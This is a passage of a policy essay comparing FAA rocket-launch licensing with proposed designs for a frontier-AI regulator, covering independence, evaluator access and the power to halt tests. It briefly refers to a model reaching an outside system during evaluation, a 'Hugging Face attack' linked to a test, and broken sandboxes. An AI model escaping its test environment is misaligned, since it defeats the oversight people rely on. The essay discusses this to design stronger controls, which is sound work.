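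The California Attorney General's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), written with four state agencies, argues that the proposal is illegal. Congress let the Secretary drop "a requirement" from "a license or permit", and California reads this power as too narrow to remove whole laws from every licence. California also objects that the FAA cannot know whether these laws will be unnecessary for rockets not yet designed. When the Air Force approved more Falcon launches from its base at Vandenberg, the decision came with 17 pages of measures to protect air, water and wildlife.

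If the FAA waived its environmental requirements for commercial launches, another agency would still carry out an environmental review at government sites such as Vandenberg. There might be no review at private sites, including the Texas base where SpaceX launches Starship. PEER's *Groups Demand FAA Reject Rule Waiving Environmental Requirements for Commercial Rocket Launches* (2026) warns of harm to wildlife, water and public health.

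The 22 reviews are weaker evidence for the industry's case than they appear, because some projects passed only after operators agreed to reduce the damage, and without a review perhaps nobody would have asked them to. California points out that none of the 13 laws has stopped a spaceport in the state, but this does not answer the complaint about delay. Scherer (2026), in *Comments to Federal Aviation Administration Regarding Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions*, suggests a more careful reform in which the FAA would exempt kinds of launches that its own records show to be harmless, keep the 12 laws that set substantive limits, and look more closely at new private sites. This fits the evidence better than a blanket waiver, and Scherer thinks it would also be more likely to survive a lawsuit.

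The waiver shows that a president can quickly change a regulator's priorities, but also that it is hard to change a written rule quietly. The FAA had to publish its proposal and invite objections, and it received more than 10,000 comments in the first eight days, according to its *Waiver of Specified Statutory Requirements for Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions* (2026). By contrast, it did not have to announce or justify its decision not to suspend Starship's licence. An AI law should therefore put the most important decisions into written rules, including which events stop a test and what evidence allows it to resume. A president could still weaken those rules, but people would notice and could go to court.

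### Designs for an AI regulator

Written rules have become more important because a new federal agency would probably have little legal independence. Gadinis writes that, after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) thinks there may be a few other exceptions but doubts that Congress could make an AI commission one of them.

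The table compares the main proposals of 2026 with the FAA's space office.

| Design | Expertise | Access to models | Power to stop a test | Protection from political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA space office | Its own analysts, with help from the military and contractors | For rockets: inspections and data required by law | Can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence | Weak, since the President directs the agency |
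| Industry-funded body | Could pay enough to recruit from developers | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | None during internal testing | Moderate, but it would report to a government supervisor |
| Government commission | Would have to recruit from scratch | Could investigate and demand reports | Emergency orders | Weak if the President can fire its members |
| Authorised private evaluators | Existing specialists, though there are few | Guaranteed if the law requires it | None unless the government acts on their findings | Fairly strong, but they depend on developers for income |
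| Standards board with auditors | Full-time experts who write the standards | Auditors inspect the developer's records and procedures | None | Strong |

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The body would test models for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part before releasing a model in the United States. The White House was soon considering a similar plan developed with the Treasury.

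The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking payment from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to avoid the problem by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members can develop conflicts of interest too. The proposed body would also hold secrets from every major developer, making it an obvious target for foreign spies. Its main weakness for licensing tests is timing, because a body that examined models only in the last 30 days before release would have had no part in approving or stopping the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

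The commission Sunstein proposes would have five members and could investigate companies, fine them, write rules and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It could therefore stop a dangerous test it knew about. Sunstein leaves open whether it should issue licences. Without them, the commission might learn of a dangerous test too late, as could happen under the FRONTIER Act. Sunstein suggests that the President could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but acknowledges that nobody could enforce the promise.

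The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would rely on private evaluators, who could start sooner than a new agency because some already test frontier models. A government could stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators by collecting the evaluators' fees from developers and assigning the evaluators itself. SpaceX likewise does not choose who reviews its launch licence. Evaluators would also need legal protection if they reported a danger that the developer disputed.

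Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes overseeing AI developers without an agency. Developers already have internal safety procedures. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for instance, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. They lack an independent standard and auditors who check that companies meet it, which Gadinis would model on international accounting. An industry club wrote the international accounting standards until 2001, when the SEC's refusal to recognise them led to reform. The standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

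This would protect rule-writers from a president who, as Gadinis notes, said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But an auditor who finds a broken sandbox cannot order a developer to stop using it. The accounting example also depends on governments, since the SEC forced the reform and national laws made companies follow the standards. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that voluntary efforts are not enough to make AI companies act in the public interest.

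No single design combines enough expertise, access, power and independence, so a government would do better to divide the work. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends separating the people who define safety from those who build testing tools and those who run evaluations. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, but none of their money would go to the people who define safety. A small government agency could issue licences, order halts, and employ enough technical staff to repeat some of the evaluators' tests.

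Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has reached an outside system. Under the licence, the test would stop automatically, and the evaluator would notify the agency and a public register at the same time. The agency's head could let the test resume but would have to publish the reasons, leaving out details that could help an attacker. A president could still dismiss an official who refused to restart the test, but the public record would show that the test had failed and who had allowed it to continue.

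### SpaceX as an AI developer

SpaceX now develops AI models as well as rockets, and it signed the September accord on AI safety alongside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It has more experience testing under a government licence than any of them. If it supported a similar system for AI, other developers would find it harder to argue that licensing makes rapid testing impossible.

SpaceX would also be hard for an AI regulator to oversee. NASA relies on the company to carry astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station, so an agency that halted one of its AI models would be confronting a supplier the government cannot easily replace. Under an industry-funded design, SpaceX would help pay for the body that judged its models. The FAA's space office already spends most of its resources on SpaceX, and one official estimated that the company accounted for 80% of the office's overtime.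 Giving the AI regulator and the FAA separate staff and budgets would make it harder for a dispute about a rocket to affect a decision about a model, although the President would still direct both agencies. The law could also bar anyone who runs a licensed company from holding a government role that influences its regulator's staff or budget, a safeguard that launch licensing lacked in 2025.
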